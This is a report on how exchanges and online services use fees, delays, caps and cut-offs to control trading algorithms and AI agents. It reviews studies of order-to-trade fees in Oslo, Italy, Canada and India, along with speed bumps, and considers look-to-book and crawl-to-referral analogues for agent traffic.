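# Fees, delays and kill switches as controls on trading algorithms and AI agents

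## Why operators charge, slow or stop automated users

Many users send messages to the same computers at a stock exchange, website or online service, so one heavy user can slow those computers down or raise their running costs for everyone else. The operator, meaning the organization that runs the system and sets its rules, can hold back an automated user in four broad ways: charge for its messages, delay them, cap their number, or cut the user off. Exchanges have used all four on trading algorithms. Operators of websites and programming services now face a similar choice about AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that choose and carry out a series of actions for someone with little supervision.

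A trading algorithm might post offers to buy and sell one company's stock on ten exchanges and revise them whenever the market moves. An AI agent told to fix a software bug might read files, submit changes, run tests and try again until the tests pass. Both can send thousands of messages to a shared system without breaking any rules.

### Why trading algorithms cancel most of their orders

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, usually at a stated price or better. If nobody will trade at that price yet, the order waits in the order book, the exchange's running list of open orders, until a new order matches it and a trade takes place, or until its sender cancels it. Most electronic exchanges fill the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first.

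A market maker posts standing offers to buy and to sell, say at 99.98 and 100.02, and earns the gap between them, called the spread. A taker accepts an offer that someone else has posted. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs react in tiny fractions of a second, took over market making in the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026).

A market maker risks losing money on stale prices. If news lifts a share's value to 100.10 while the market maker is still offering to sell at 100.02, the first taker to accept gains eight cents a share and the market maker loses the same amount. Traders call this latency arbitrage. To avoid it, the market maker tries to cancel its offer and post a new price first. Market makers also cancel orders in the ordinary course of business, even without news. Citadel Securities, a market maker with an interest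 in the matter, gives a simple example in *Why Restricting Cancel Rates Can Increase Bid Ask Spreads* (2021). After a taker accepts its offer to sell, the market maker raises both of its prices, which means cancelling its existing offer to buy. It has then cancelled one of its two original orders, a cancellation rate of 50%.

*Algos gone wild* (Khomyn and Putniņš, 2021) uses a small model of a market maker who can watch any number of signals, such as the price of a related share. Let *m* be the number of takers who arrive per minute, and *u* the number of times per minute that a signal changes in a way that calls for new prices. If the market maker ignores the signal, the chance that an arriving taker finds a stale price is *u*/(*m* + *u*). If each trade at a stale price costs the market maker *k*, watching the signal saves *m* × *k* × *u*/(*m* + *u*) per minute. The market maker watches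 the signal whenever that saving exceeds the cost of the data and computing.

Each useful change leads to two messages, one for each side of the quote, and so does each trade. The order-to-trade ratio is the number of orders a trader sends, changes or cancels divided by the number of trades it makes. If *U* is the number of useful changes per minute across all the signals the market maker watches, and *m* is its number of trades per minute, the ratio is 2 + 2*U*/*m*. With one trade and thirty useful changes a minute, that is 62. If the market maker copies its offers to ten exchanges with equal shares of the trading, each exchange still receives about 62 messages a minute but handles a trade only every ten minutes. The ratio at each exchange is then about 620, even though the market maker is no more aggressive. Something like this happened in the United States, where the average stock traded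 on about two exchanges in 1998 and ten in 2018, while computing and data storage became far cheaper.

Cancelling was common even before then. *Limit Order Books* (2010), a survey of the field, cites studies of several markets in which traders cancelled roughly 70% to more than 80% of their orders. Khomyn and Putniņš put the figure at 97% for US stocks. According to *Conditional Frequency* data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, about 57% of cancellations in large stocks in the last quarter of 2025 came within a tenth of a second of posting, and 76% within a second. The SEC's *Quote Life Report Methodology* (2021) defines large stocks as those of the 100 biggest companies by market value.

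Not all cancellations are responses to news. The SEC's *Quote Lifetime Distributions* (2013) showed cancellations bunching at 2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 5 milliseconds, with no matching bunches among trades, and SEC staff inferred that some algorithms cancel on a timer. Other cancellations are part of spoofing, in which a trader posts orders to mislead others and withdraws them before anyone can accept. Khomyn and Putniņš compared actual order-to-trade ratios in 2018 with the levels their model predicts for honest market making. Most fell within those levels, and 17% exceeded them. Because the model is deliberately simple, a ratio above the predicted levels is a reason to investigate a trader but falls well short of proof of deception.

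### Requests from crawlers and AI agents

Outside finance, programs often reach a shared system through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program can use to get data from another or have it perform an action. They can also use web pages built for people. A web crawler visits many pages and copies their contents, which may be used for a search engine or to train an AI model. An AI agent may also read pages, but it acts on what it reads, for example by filling in a form or changing a file. The agent's deployer is the person or firm that puts it to work and pays for its use. The deployer typically sets a goal and leaves the individual requests to the agent, so a request may be sent without any person having decided on it.

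GitHub, a service where programmers store and jointly edit code, began a plan in October 2025 to expand its capacity tenfold, but by February had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale (GitHub, 2026). It attributed this mainly to agent-driven software development. A single pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into a project, can involve file storage, permission checks, automated tests, search, notifications and databases, so one action by an agent can create work for many machines.

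GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* reports that monthly commits, or saved changes, rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion by August. On August 17, traffic reached a new peak, a component failed to scale with it, and the resulting outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. Errors in some services then set off a retry loop in users' software, which added more traffic during the recovery. GitHub blamed its own failure to add capacity in time. It did not say how much of the growth came from agents and how much from people.

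The wider web shows a similar rise. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026), by Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate from the security firm HUMAN Security that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year. Crawlers gathering training data still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, so agents can account for at most a third of it. The figures also need some care because both companies sell protection against bots.

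Traffic volume is a poor guide to cost, because two requests that look identical in a log may cost the operator very different amounts. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, keeps copies of popular pages in caches, which can answer requests without using the main data centres. The caches often answer requests from human readers. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which the caches are less likely to hold, and bots account for 65% of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic.

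### External costs and corrective charges

An external cost is one that a party imposes on others and does not pay itself. The market maker's calculation above includes only its own data and computing expenses. Without a fee on messages, it pays nothing extra to copy an offer to one more exchange, but the exchange, the other traders and the regulator must all carry, process or store the additional data. The New York Stock Exchange was already receiving four to five terabytes of data a day in 2013.

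In 2012 the Oslo Stock Exchange introduced a fee for traders with very high order-to-trade ratios. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2017), a study of that fee, compares such trading to driving on a congested road. A driver who joins a busy road loses some time but also slightly delays everyone behind, and has no reason to take that delay into account. A congestion charge provides a reason. Its main purpose is to move journeys out of the rush hour, and raising revenue is secondary. The exchange's chief executive, Bente Landsnes, argued similarly that disproportionate numbers of orders cost their sender nothing but cause "indirect costs that the whole market has to bear".

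This kind of charge is a corrective charge, which in textbook form equals the cost that one more unit of the behaviour imposes on others. Suppose each message costs everyone else three cents. If messages are free, a trader who values a message at one cent will send it, and society loses two cents. If the operator charges three cents, that trader stops, while a trader who values a message at ten cents pays and continues. The operator doesn't have to judge which messages are worthwhile, but it does have to know the cost to others, which can't be measured directly.

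Messages can also benefit people other than the sender. Takers gain when a market maker's revisions keep its prices current. In the model of Khomyn and Putniņš, each revision that a signal prompts saves the market maker *m* × *k*/(*m* + *u*) on average, before the cost of watching. A fee of *f* per message would reduce that saving by 2*f*, since a revision needs two messages. The market maker would then ignore some signals, starting with those that call for many revisions per trade, and would probably want a wider spread to compensate for trading at outdated prices more often. A fee that cuts traffic can therefore make trading more expensive for people who send very few messages.

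Most exchanges are now for-profit companies, and high-frequency traders bring them business. Jørgensen and colleagues describe exchanges as looking for ways to limit message traffic without driving these traders away. Exchanges with that aim may charge less than the external cost would justify.

### Charging, delaying, capping and stopping

A charge lets users send any message they are willing to pay for, so valuable messages still get through. However, the operator cannot be sure beforehand how much traffic will remain, which matters when a system is close to failing.

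A delay lets every message through but reduces the advantage of arriving first. It has little effect on users who can wait. According to Aldridge, the US exchange IEX holds all incoming orders for 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), which matters to high-frequency traders but to hardly anyone else.

With a cap, the operator sets the maximum quantity directly. On the web this is usually a rate limit, which restricts how many requests one account may make in a given time. After the August outage, GitHub began limiting the retries that its own services send one another. A cap makes load more predictable than a price does, but once a user reaches it, their urgent requests get no priority over trivial ones.

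Stopping a participant means cancelling its open orders, revoking its access or blocking its traffic. GitHub (2026) ended one incident in June by blocking an anomalous traffic pattern, after which error rates returned to normal. The operator must be confident enough that the traffic should not be there, but it does not have to estimate the burden each message imposes. If it is wrong, it ends any useful work the user was doing.

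### When a charge should work

These controls change the system around a program, not the program itself. Much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, concentrates on the program. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* that this is only part of the task in a market. They use the term "market core" for the rules that govern how orders enter, take priority, match and remain in the book. If those rules reward speed or delay, a program that learns from its results may learn to race, hold back or withdraw its offers. Such conduct can be rational under the rules, and correcting one program would leave the reward in place for the next.

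A market designer can guarantee some outcomes but only influence others. Rules can ensure that every trade respects the stated order of priority, and formal methods can in principle prove that they do. Such a proof can't show whether manipulation or latency arbitrage will occur, because both depend on how participants respond to the rules. Fees act on this strategic behaviour, so evidence is needed to determine their effect.

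Inverso and colleagues supply none of that evidence, since theirs is a workshop position paper without experiments. But they cite an older result by Gode and Sunder (1993), who simulated traders that bid at random in a market. As Aldridge summarises it, these traders came close to the efficiency of human traders only when a budget rule forbade loss-making trades. Rules can evidently produce much of this efficiency. But the result applies only partly to AI agents, because they might look for gaps in the rules, which random bidders don't do.

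Four conditions seem necessary before we can expect a charge to change what a machine does. They are this report's own working test, not an established result, and later sections check them against the evidence.

1. The operator can tell who is acting.
2. The operator can count the behaviour that does the harm.
3. The cost reaches whoever decides the behaviour.
4. There is no cheaper way round.

An exchange can identify its users more easily than a website can, because its records tie each order to a member firm, while a website may see little more than a network address. When GitHub's search system became overloaded in April 2026, GitHub thought the likely cause was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A website can't charge the person behind a botnet, because that person has no account to bill.

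It is hard to count orders or page requests in a way that reflects the harm or load they cause. An order-to-trade ratio counts an honest market maker's revisions together with a spoofer's false orders, and a flat price per page would charge the same for a cached Wikipedia article as for one that the main data centre has to fetch.

Trading firms fit the third condition well because the firm that pays the fee also writes the algorithm. Jørgensen and colleagues expected successful firms to build the fee's rules into their programs and re-optimise, and measured ratios in Oslo did fall. With an AI agent, the deployer gets the bill but the model chooses the requests, and it may have no information about their price. In that case, a large invoice at the end of the month doesn't affect the agent's behaviour until the deployer changes its instructions or budget.

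Traders could avoid the fee on some shares by using another venue, because about 50 of the 200 to 300 companies listed in Oslo also had significant trading elsewhere. An AI agent may not even need to switch operators. If an operator's API charges for information that its public web page provides for free, the agent can read the page instead.

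## Fees on orders that never become trades

An order-to-trade fee charges a trading firm for sending many more orders than it completes trades. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced an early one in 2005, and several stock exchanges followed. The usual formula is:

fee = rate × max(0, counted orders − threshold × trades)

The threshold multiplied by the number of trades gives the firm a free allowance, and a firm that stays within its allowance pays nothing.

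Suppose a firm sends 1,000,000 counted orders in a month and makes 10,000 trades, a ratio of 100:1. The Oslo Stock Exchange set its threshold at 70:1, so 700,000 of the orders are free and the firm pays for the other 300,000. At Oslo's rate of 0.05 Norwegian kroner (NOK) per order, the bill is NOK 15,000, about $2,600 at 2012 exchange rates.

The bill depends heavily on which orders count. Oslo exempted orders that stayed unchanged in the book for more than one second. If 20% of the firm's orders qualify for this exemption, 800,000 still count, 100,000 are chargeable and the bill falls to NOK 5,000. If 30% qualify, the firm owes nothing. It could reach 30% by leaving some orders in place a little longer, without sending fewer messages.

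A firm above the threshold could also make more trades, since each one adds 70 orders to its allowance and so saves it NOK 3.50. That tempts firms to make tiny trades just to improve their ratio, a risk that Friederich and Payne raised in a 2012 UK Government Office for Science pilot study, *Order to trade ratios and their impact on Italian stock market quality*. Oslo's rules partly guard against this by ignoring executed orders worth less than NOK 500.

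A textbook corrective charge would apply to every order, since each of the 700,000 free orders loads the exchange's computers as much as each of the 300,000 chargeable ones. This formula instead uses trades as a sign that a firm's orders were worth carrying, and charges only when the firm makes too few trades for the number of orders it sends.

### Five fees in four markets

Exchanges and regulators in Norway, Italy, Canada and India introduced five such fees between 2009 and 2012. Economists have studied the fees as natural experiments, in which a rule change affects some traders or shares and researchers look for a comparison that shows what would have happened without it.

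| Market and start | Period | What counts | Allowance and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, National Stock Exchange, October 2009 | Day | All orders for equity derivatives | Charges in bands above a threshold |
| Canada, all stock markets, April 2012 | Month | All messages | No allowance; about $0.00022 per message |
| Italy, Borsa Italiana, April 2012 | Day | All orders entered | 100 per trade; then €0.01 per order, €0.02 above 500:1 and €0.025 above 1,000:1, up to €1,000 a day |
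| India, National Stock Exchange, July 2012 | Day | Algorithmic orders for equity derivatives, priced more than 1% from the last trade | Charges above a threshold, doubled in May 2013 |
| Oslo Stock Exchange, September 2012 | Month | Orders cancelled, or changed for the worse, within one second | 70 per trade; then NOK 0.05 per order |

The fees had different purposes. India's exchange wanted to protect its systems after finding that members' "unproductive orders" slowed them for everyone else. Canada's market regulator, a non-profit body, wanted to recover the cost of its surveillance computers from the firms that generated the data. Italy's regulator, CONSOB, was worried about overloaded systems and about orders that vanish before anyone can accept them, giving a false picture of the market.

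High-frequency trading firms themselves supported some of these schemes. According to the Government Office for Science pilot, they and some exchanges saw the fees as a way to curb badly written programs that send thousands of pointless messages. Regulators and large investors had broader hopes, including less manipulation and an end to the costly race for speed. A fee aimed at careless code can be set so that competent firms never pay it, but a fee meant to change trading strategies has to affect those firms too.

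Oslo's fee was deliberately lenient toward market makers. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that when a market maker raises both of its prices, the higher buying price is exempt because it is an improvement for other traders, so only about half of the market maker's changes can count. Under the published rules, a spoofer who leaves a false order in the book for two seconds would escape the fee, although they expected it to catch spoofers.

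Italy's daily cap of €1,000 gave the heaviest senders no financial reason to hold back once they reached it. At one cent per order, a firm hit the cap when it was 100,000 orders over its allowance. The daily calculation was stricter than Oslo's in another way, though, since a firm couldn't offset a busy day against a quiet one.

### Did traders send fewer messages?

In Canada, charging fees for messages reduced their number. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) reports that the number of messages fell by about 30% between March and April 2012. This was a large response to a tiny fee. A million messages cost only about $220, and a typical order for 200 shares earned its sender a rebate of at least 62 cents from the exchange when it traded, enough to pay for about 2,800 messages.

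The paper's explanation is that traders didn't know the fee in advance. After each month ended, the regulator divided its costs among firms by their share of all trades and messages. To predict its April bill, a firm would have had to forecast everyone else's activity across about 4,000 securities. Part of the 30% may therefore be a response to uncertainty, which would fade once firms had seen a few invoices.

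The Italian response was also out of proportion to the sums involved. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, cite CONSOB's finding that only seven of perhaps ninety firms had average ratios above 100:1 before the fee. One averaged 1,947:1. After the fee began, the daily ratio for the whole market dropped from between 30:1 and 200:1 to 10:1 or less, and revenue from the fee would have been close to zero. Friederich and Payne doubt that a maximum of €1,000 a day explains this. They suspect that the few firms concerned took the fee as a warning and feared tougher measures. If so, people at those firms changed the algorithms because of what they thought the regulator might do next.

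Oslo's fee may have reduced order-to-trade ratios by less than the measured drop suggests. The average ratio across 119 shares was 24.4 in autumn 2011, 17.3 in spring 2012 and 16.7 in autumn 2012, after the fee had begun. Most of the fall thus happened before the exchange announced its plan in late May. To separate the fee's effect from this trend, Jørgensen and colleagues compared shares whose ratio had exceeded 50 on at least one day early in the year with shares whose ratio had not. Between May and September, the ratio in the first group fell by about 11 relative to the second, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

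They also followed individual exchange members. In 64 cases where a member had a ratio above 50 in a particular share in May, the ratio was on average 36% lower in September. This looks like a reaction to the fee, though unusually high ratios tend to fall under any rules. If traders were watching their monthly totals, those with high ratios in early September should have reduced them later in the month, but the average reduction was only 3% and the median was zero.

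The exchange told the researchers that no trader had yet paid the fee. The fee may have worked as a deterrent, with traders adjusting just enough to avoid it, or the exemptions may have left few traders at risk of paying it. The study can't fully distinguish these explanations because its ratios include every order, while the exchange counted mainly short-lived ones.

The two Indian fees are useful to compare because the same exchange tried a broad fee and then a narrow one. In *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas studied single-stock futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a company's shares at a later date, and used similar companies without futures as a comparison group. The fees applied to the futures but not to trading in the shares themselves. After the 2009 fee, the average order-to-trade ratio for futures fell by 4.2 from about 26. The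 ratio for the underlying shares rose slightly, which suggests that traders moved some of their order-heavy strategies to the market without a fee.

The 2012 fee had no measurable effect on the overall ratio of orders to trades. The fee exempted orders priced within 1% of the last trade, and the share of futures orders outside that range fell by 13 percentage points. Traders apparently priced their orders closer to the last trade and kept sending about as many.

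### Effects on spreads and depth

Researchers usually judge whether a fee has harmed a market by looking at the spread and at depth, the quantity on offer at or near the best posted prices. A market with a narrow spread but little depth is cheap for someone buying a hundred shares but expensive for a pension fund buying a million.

Italy's fee is the clearest case of harm. Friederich and Payne matched 51 Italian shares with 51 similar ones from France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, and followed both groups for two months before and after the fee. Relative to the comparison group, depth fell by about 20% at the best prices and by about 30% across the five best price levels. Prices moved around 45% more over a run of ten trades. Spreads widened by similar amounts in both groups, so the fee doesn't seem to have affected them.

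Depth fell most in the shares of large companies, where it dropped by about 40% at the best prices. Across the combined order books of all the electronic markets that traded these shares, depth fell by almost as much as in Milan alone, so the missing orders had not simply gone to other exchanges. One possible reason is that a few firms were making markets everywhere and cut back everywhere at once.

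Jørgensen and colleagues instead report a 15% increase in Italian spreads, citing Friederich and Payne. That figure probably comes from the 2012 pilot, which found that Italian spreads rose by 10 to 20% after the fee. Spreads elsewhere in Europe also rose, however, and the increase relative to other markets was about 7%. The pilot used only about three weeks of data after the change, and its comparison group was just a set of large European companies. The 2015 article covers a longer period and uses properly matched shares, so its finding of unchanged spreads and reduced depth should replace the earlier one.

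Even the loss of depth may have been temporary. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Gunther Capelle-Blancard that found no significant effect on Italian liquidity or volatility over a longer period.

In Canada the spread widened by 9%. Malinova and colleagues attribute this to market makers who updated their prices less often and wanted compensation for the added risk. The 2013 draft of their study finds that large investors paid more to trade immediately, while small private investors did not. However, the private investors lost money on their own standing offers, which more often traded just before the price moved against them. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a 2016 version in which trading costs rose for private investors as well, so the 2013 draft isn't reliable evidence that this group was protected.

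There was no such damage in Oslo. Spreads and depth improved between autumn 2011 and autumn 2012, and the comparison between high-ratio and low-ratio shares shows no significant effect of the fee in either direction. Trading conditions in Oslo also did not worsen relative to those on rival exchanges trading the same shares.

Liquidity improved after India's first fee. The quoted half-spread on futures fell by 0.058 percentage points from an average of 0.19%, and depth rose by about 14 to 15%. Prices became less volatile, although they seem to have absorbed new information a little more slowly over very short intervals. The second fee made little difference to most of these measures.

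An earlier draft of the Indian study, *Do regulatory hurdles on algorithmic trading work?* (Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas, 2015), reported the opposite result for 2009, that market quality had declined. The draft compared futures on India's 50 leading shares before and after the fee. It adjusted statistically for market conditions but had no comparison group of unaffected shares, so other events in late 2009 could have influenced the result. The later version, published in the *Journal of Financial Markets* (2023), is more reliable because it adds that group.

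However, only 39 of the 156 companies with futures had a match, and the 100 most traded shares are unlikely to have one, according to the paper. The improvement is therefore well supported for mid-sized companies but uncertain for the largest, where Italy's fee did the most damage. As a second event, the draft examines the doubled fee of May 2013, while the article examines the new fee of July 2012. Both report little change.

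### Whose orders the fee removes

Jørgensen and colleagues attribute Oslo's better outcome to its exemptions, which spared the orders that other traders find useful. This explanation is plausible for Norway and Italy, but it doesn't fit India. Trading there improved under a 2009 fee with no exemptions, while a 2012 fee with generous exemptions had almost no effect.

Who sent the orders seems to explain more. In India in 2009, a mixed group that included private investors and informal fund managers reduced their order-to-trade ratios the most. Institutions and firms trading with their own money did not reduce theirs significantly. After the fee removed surplus orders that had been hindering market makers, the traders who post standing offers, they lost less to sudden price movements. Firms trading with their own money benefited most.

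In Canada and probably in Italy, market makers cut back. Friederich and Payne cite research finding that market making accounted for more than 80% of high-frequency firms' orders on Nordic exchanges. In a market like that, a fee on high order-to-trade ratios falls mostly on market makers. This explanation of the differences is tentative because it rests on five events in markets that also differed in size, technology and rules.

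Honest market makers can easily exceed the thresholds in these schemes. Under Khomyn and Putniņš's formula, a market maker on a single exchange exceeds Oslo's 70:1 threshold, before any exemptions, if it receives more than 34 useful updates to its information per trade. If the same trading is spread evenly over ten exchanges, 2.5 useful updates per trade are enough.

Real markets differ just as much. In their US data for 1998 to 2018, the average daily ratio was about 17 for ordinary shares and 349 for exchange-traded funds. Such a fund often tracks an index, so its market maker constantly has relevant new prices to respond to. The average ratio was 41 on the New York Stock Exchange, which had 41% of trading in the sample, and 158 on Nasdaq's Philadelphia exchange, which had less than 1%. A uniform threshold would fall most heavily on small exchanges, on funds and on volatile shares that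 few people trade, where market makers are hardest to attract.

Khomyn and Putniņš recommend a separate benchmark for each share, exchange and day. This would avoid that problem but requires much more information than a flat threshold. An operator has to know what normal, useful activity looks like in each part of its system, and this changes as technology changes.

### The European Union's rule

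European law requires trading venues to have systems that limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions, but lets each venue choose its own maximum. The requirement appeared in a 2011 draft of the directive known as MiFID II and has applied since January 2018. A supplementary regulation, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/566, sets out how to calculate the ratio.

A venue must work out two ratios for each member and each financial instrument, at least at the end of every trading session:

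- by number: (number of orders ÷ number of transactions) − 1
- by volume: (volume of orders ÷ volume of transactions) − 1

The firm in the opening example, with 1,000,000 orders and 10,000 trades, would have a ratio of 99 by number if all its activity were in one stock on one day. A member breaks the limit if it exceeds either maximum. The second ratio, by volume, discourages padding because a hundred trades of one share each add a hundred transactions but almost no volume.

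The rule is a cap, so it doesn't oblige anyone to charge for excess orders. The directive allows member states to let exchanges charge more for cancelled orders than for executed ones, and to vary the fee with how long an order stayed in the book. Oslo's one-second exemption is also based on time in the book.

### What could stand in for the trade

An AI agent that reads web pages or calls an API makes many requests but usually no trades, so an operator who wanted to use the same formula would need to replace trades with another outcome. Trades work in the formula because the exchange can see them, they commit the trader's money, and they require someone else to agree. Few things AI agents do online have all three properties.

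Airline booking systems also handle many requests that never become sales. Travel companies have long tracked the look-to-book ratio, the number of searches for each booking. Every search uses computing power to find seats and calculate fares, but the income comes from bookings. Duffel, whose API lets travel businesses search for and book flights, published a charge with the same structure as Oslo's. Its 2025 price list allowed 1,500 searches per booking and charged half a US cent for each search beyond that.

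A travel assistant built on an AI model might try 200 combinations of dates and airports for each customer. If one customer in twenty books, it makes 4,000 searches per booking. Under those terms, 2,500 of them are chargeable, which adds $12.50 to the cost of each booking. To reduce this cost, the deployer could cut searches that do little for the customer by reusing recent results or having the agent ask about dates and budget first.

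Duffel's search fee meets most of the conditions for an effective charge. Duffel knows which account is searching, can count the searches and bills a business that controls the software. Using false bookings to improve the ratio of searches to bookings is also difficult, because the business would have to buy each ticket and then get a refund. A deployer might still avoid the fee by sending the agent to airlines' public websites.

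However, look-to-book charges, like order-to-trade fees, do not distinguish useful activity from malfunction. An agent that checks a fare every hour for six weeks and then books once has a ratio of about 1,000:1, and one that watches ten routes has a ratio of about 10,000:1. Neither is malfunctioning, because patient comparison is a large part of what people would want such an agent for. It may also help other travellers by making airlines compete harder. The charge treats these agents like one stuck in a loop, much as Italy's fee treated market makers like firms with careless code.

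For publishers, the closest equivalent of a booking is a visitor. Many sites let search engines crawl and copy their pages in return for the readers the engines sent. Cloudflare measures this exchange with a crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers request for every visitor its services send. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) put the July 2025 ratio at about 5 for Google, 1,100 for OpenAI and 38,000 for Anthropic. Anthropic's ratio had been around 287,000 in January, so these figures can change quickly.

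These figures probably overstate the imbalance somewhat. Cloudflare identifies a referral by a line in the visitor's request that names the previous page, and phone and computer apps often omit that line. The ratio also combines different activities. A crawler collecting training data has no particular reader to send to the page, while an AI agent looking something up for a user may answer the question so well that the user never visits.

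Referrals are a poor substitute for trades as the basis for a fee, because the deployer of a single agent has little control over them. A trading firm can decide to trade more or cancel less, but whether a reader clicks on a link depends on the reader, the design of the AI company's product and how complete the answer was. A fee on high crawl-to-referral ratios could push AI companies to display links more prominently, which publishers would welcome, but it would do little to reduce an agent's wasteful requests.

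Other outcomes are easier to fake than trades. GitHub could in principle count the requests an agent makes for each change that a project accepts. When an agent works on someone else's project, a maintainer has to approve the change, much as a trade needs another party's agreement. But in its deployer's own project, the agent could approve many trivial changes and raise the number of requests it is allowed with almost no effort. A good programming agent may also run many tests that fail before it finds a solution, so a fee on failed attempts would encourage it to test less.

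Many useful tasks an agent does, such as reading a manual, checking whether a service is working or finding that no suitable flight exists, produce no countable result. With no qualifying outcomes, the allowance is zero and every request is charged, so the formula becomes rate × requests. The operator then no longer has any indication of which requests were worthwhile.

Oslo's exemptions suggest a different adaptation, in which the operator focuses less on outcomes and more on which requests to count. Wikimedia's expensive traffic is largely requests that its caches can't answer. Such a site could leave cached pages free and count only the requests that reach its main data centres. The count would then track the site's costs much more closely than a ratio does, and the site wouldn't have to judge what the agent achieved. But the deployer would need some way to tell beforehand which pages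 are cached, because an agent that learns a page's price only after requesting it can't take the price into account. Oslo's traders didn't have this problem, since they knew that an order became free after one second and could write that into their programs.

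## Speed bumps, batch auctions and fees on fast traders

Order-to-trade fees make it more expensive to cancel an order but do not stop latency arbitrage. Some markets have tried to deal with it directly by holding certain orders for a fraction of a second, matching orders in batches, or charging takers enough that small profits from stale prices are not worth pursuing.

### The race for a stale price

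In the earlier example, a market maker had prices of 99.98 and 100.02 when news lifted the share's value to 100.10. Suppose it has four rivals with equally fast computers and connections.

1. All five firms receive the news at the same moment.
2. The market maker sends a message cancelling its offer to sell. Each of its four rivals sends an order to buy at 100.02.
3. The exchange processes the five messages one at a time, in order of arrival.
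4. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody trades. If a rival's order arrives first, that rival gains eight cents a share at the market maker's expense, and the other three get nothing.

When all five firms are equally fast, tiny random differences decide the order, so each firm's message has a one in five chance of arriving first. The market maker has to beat all four rivals, so it loses four races out of five. With *N* firms in the race, it loses with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 50% against one rival and 90% against nine.

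Budish, Cramton and Shim showed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that ordinary traders pay for these races. In a simplified version of their model, four ordinary traders trade with the market maker for each piece of news, and each pays it half the spread, or two cents a share. The market maker earns eight cents from them and loses an average of 6.4 cents to its rivals, so it keeps 1.6 cents. Each rival wins one race in five and also averages 1.6 cents. No firm would gain by switching roles or offering a narrower spread. If five more firms join, each firm's share drops to 0.8 cents, but the spread does not change.

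A firm slightly faster than the others could win every race and collect the whole eight cents. Every firm therefore has a reason to buy faster equipment, and once they all have it, they are equally fast again.

Most market data omit failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they don't show who lost each race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used London Stock Exchange messages from 2015 that included these attempts. It found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

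The average race was worth only about half a tick, the smallest step by which a price can change, but ending the races would cut the market's cost of liquidity by an estimated 17%. The sums at stake in stock markets worldwide come to an estimated $5 billion or so a year, though this figure is extrapolated from a single exchange.

### Delaying everyone or only takers

A symmetric speed bump delays every message by the same amount, so the fastest firm's order still arrives first. IEX's 350-microsecond delay is symmetric. It mainly protects pegged orders, whose prices IEX keeps in line with the best prices on other exchanges. IEX adjusts those prices without the delay, so it can usually move a pegged order before a fast trader's order arrives.

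An asymmetric speed bump delays takers' orders but lets cancellations through at once. In the race above, a one-millisecond delay would let the market maker win even if it reacted almost a millisecond later than its rivals. This is a wide margin, because a typical race in London was over within ten microseconds.

Some exchanges also vary the delay randomly from one order to the next. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (Khapko and Zoican, 2019) lists the delays that several exchanges had introduced by 2019.

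| Exchange | Start | Orders delayed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX, United States | October 2013 | All | 350 microseconds |
| Aequitas NEO, Canada | March 2015 | Takers' orders | 3 to 9 milliseconds |
| TSX Alpha, Canada | September 2015 | Takers' orders | 1 to 3 milliseconds, at random |
| Thomson Reuters, United States | June 2016 | All except cancellations | 0 to 3 milliseconds |
| NYSE American, United States | July 2017 | All | 350 microseconds |
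| Eurex, Germany | June 2019 | Takers' orders | 1 or 3 milliseconds |

Baldauf and Mollner (2019), in *Asymmetric speed bumps*, argue that delaying takers also preserves investors' incentive to do research. An investor whose research shows that a share is underpriced may send orders to several exchanges, and these arrive at slightly different times. Fast traders see the first purchase, guess the reason and race to buy the share on the other exchanges. They profit from the investor's research, which gives investors less reason to do any. An asymmetric delay prevents this by giving market makers time to cancel their quotes before the fast traders' orders go through.

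The investor may still find the remaining offers gone, since the market makers also saw the first purchase. Baldauf and Mollner accept this drawback because market makers who can avoid such losses can quote narrower spreads, and in their model competition makes them pass on at least part of the gain. The evidence for this prediction from real exchanges is mixed.

### An experiment on the demand for speed

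Researchers rarely see what trading firms spend on speed, because the firms keep their technology secret. Khapko and Zoican therefore ran a pilot experiment with 56 management students at the University of Toronto, most of them in groups of three. In each round, a computer acting as market maker mistakenly offered an asset worth 100 coins for free and took five seconds on average to withdraw the offer. The student whose order arrived first won the 100 coins, provided it arrived before the withdrawal.

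Before each round the students received 10 or 20 coins, which they could keep or spend on speed. A student who spent nothing took five seconds to react on average, and spending everything cut that average to 2, 1.25 or 0.5 seconds, depending on the technology available to the group. The students played 4 practice rounds and 28 real ones, some without a speed bump and others with delays averaging one, three or five seconds.

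The experiment drew reaction times from an exponential distribution, so delaying only the takers by *d* seconds multiplies the computer market maker's chance of losing a race by *e*^(−*d*/*a*), where *a* is the market maker's average reaction time. If three students bought no speed, the market maker would lose 75% of races without a delay. Delays of one, three and five seconds would lower that to 61%, 41% and 28%.

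Without a speed bump, students spent 75% of their coins on speed. A fixed symmetric delay left that share unchanged. When the delay applied only to the students, the share fell by roughly 20%, to about 60%. Lengthening a fixed asymmetric delay by two seconds reduced spending by a further 8%. With a random symmetric delay, students spent 71%, a difference from 75% that could easily be chance, although theory suggested that such a delay would encourage spending.

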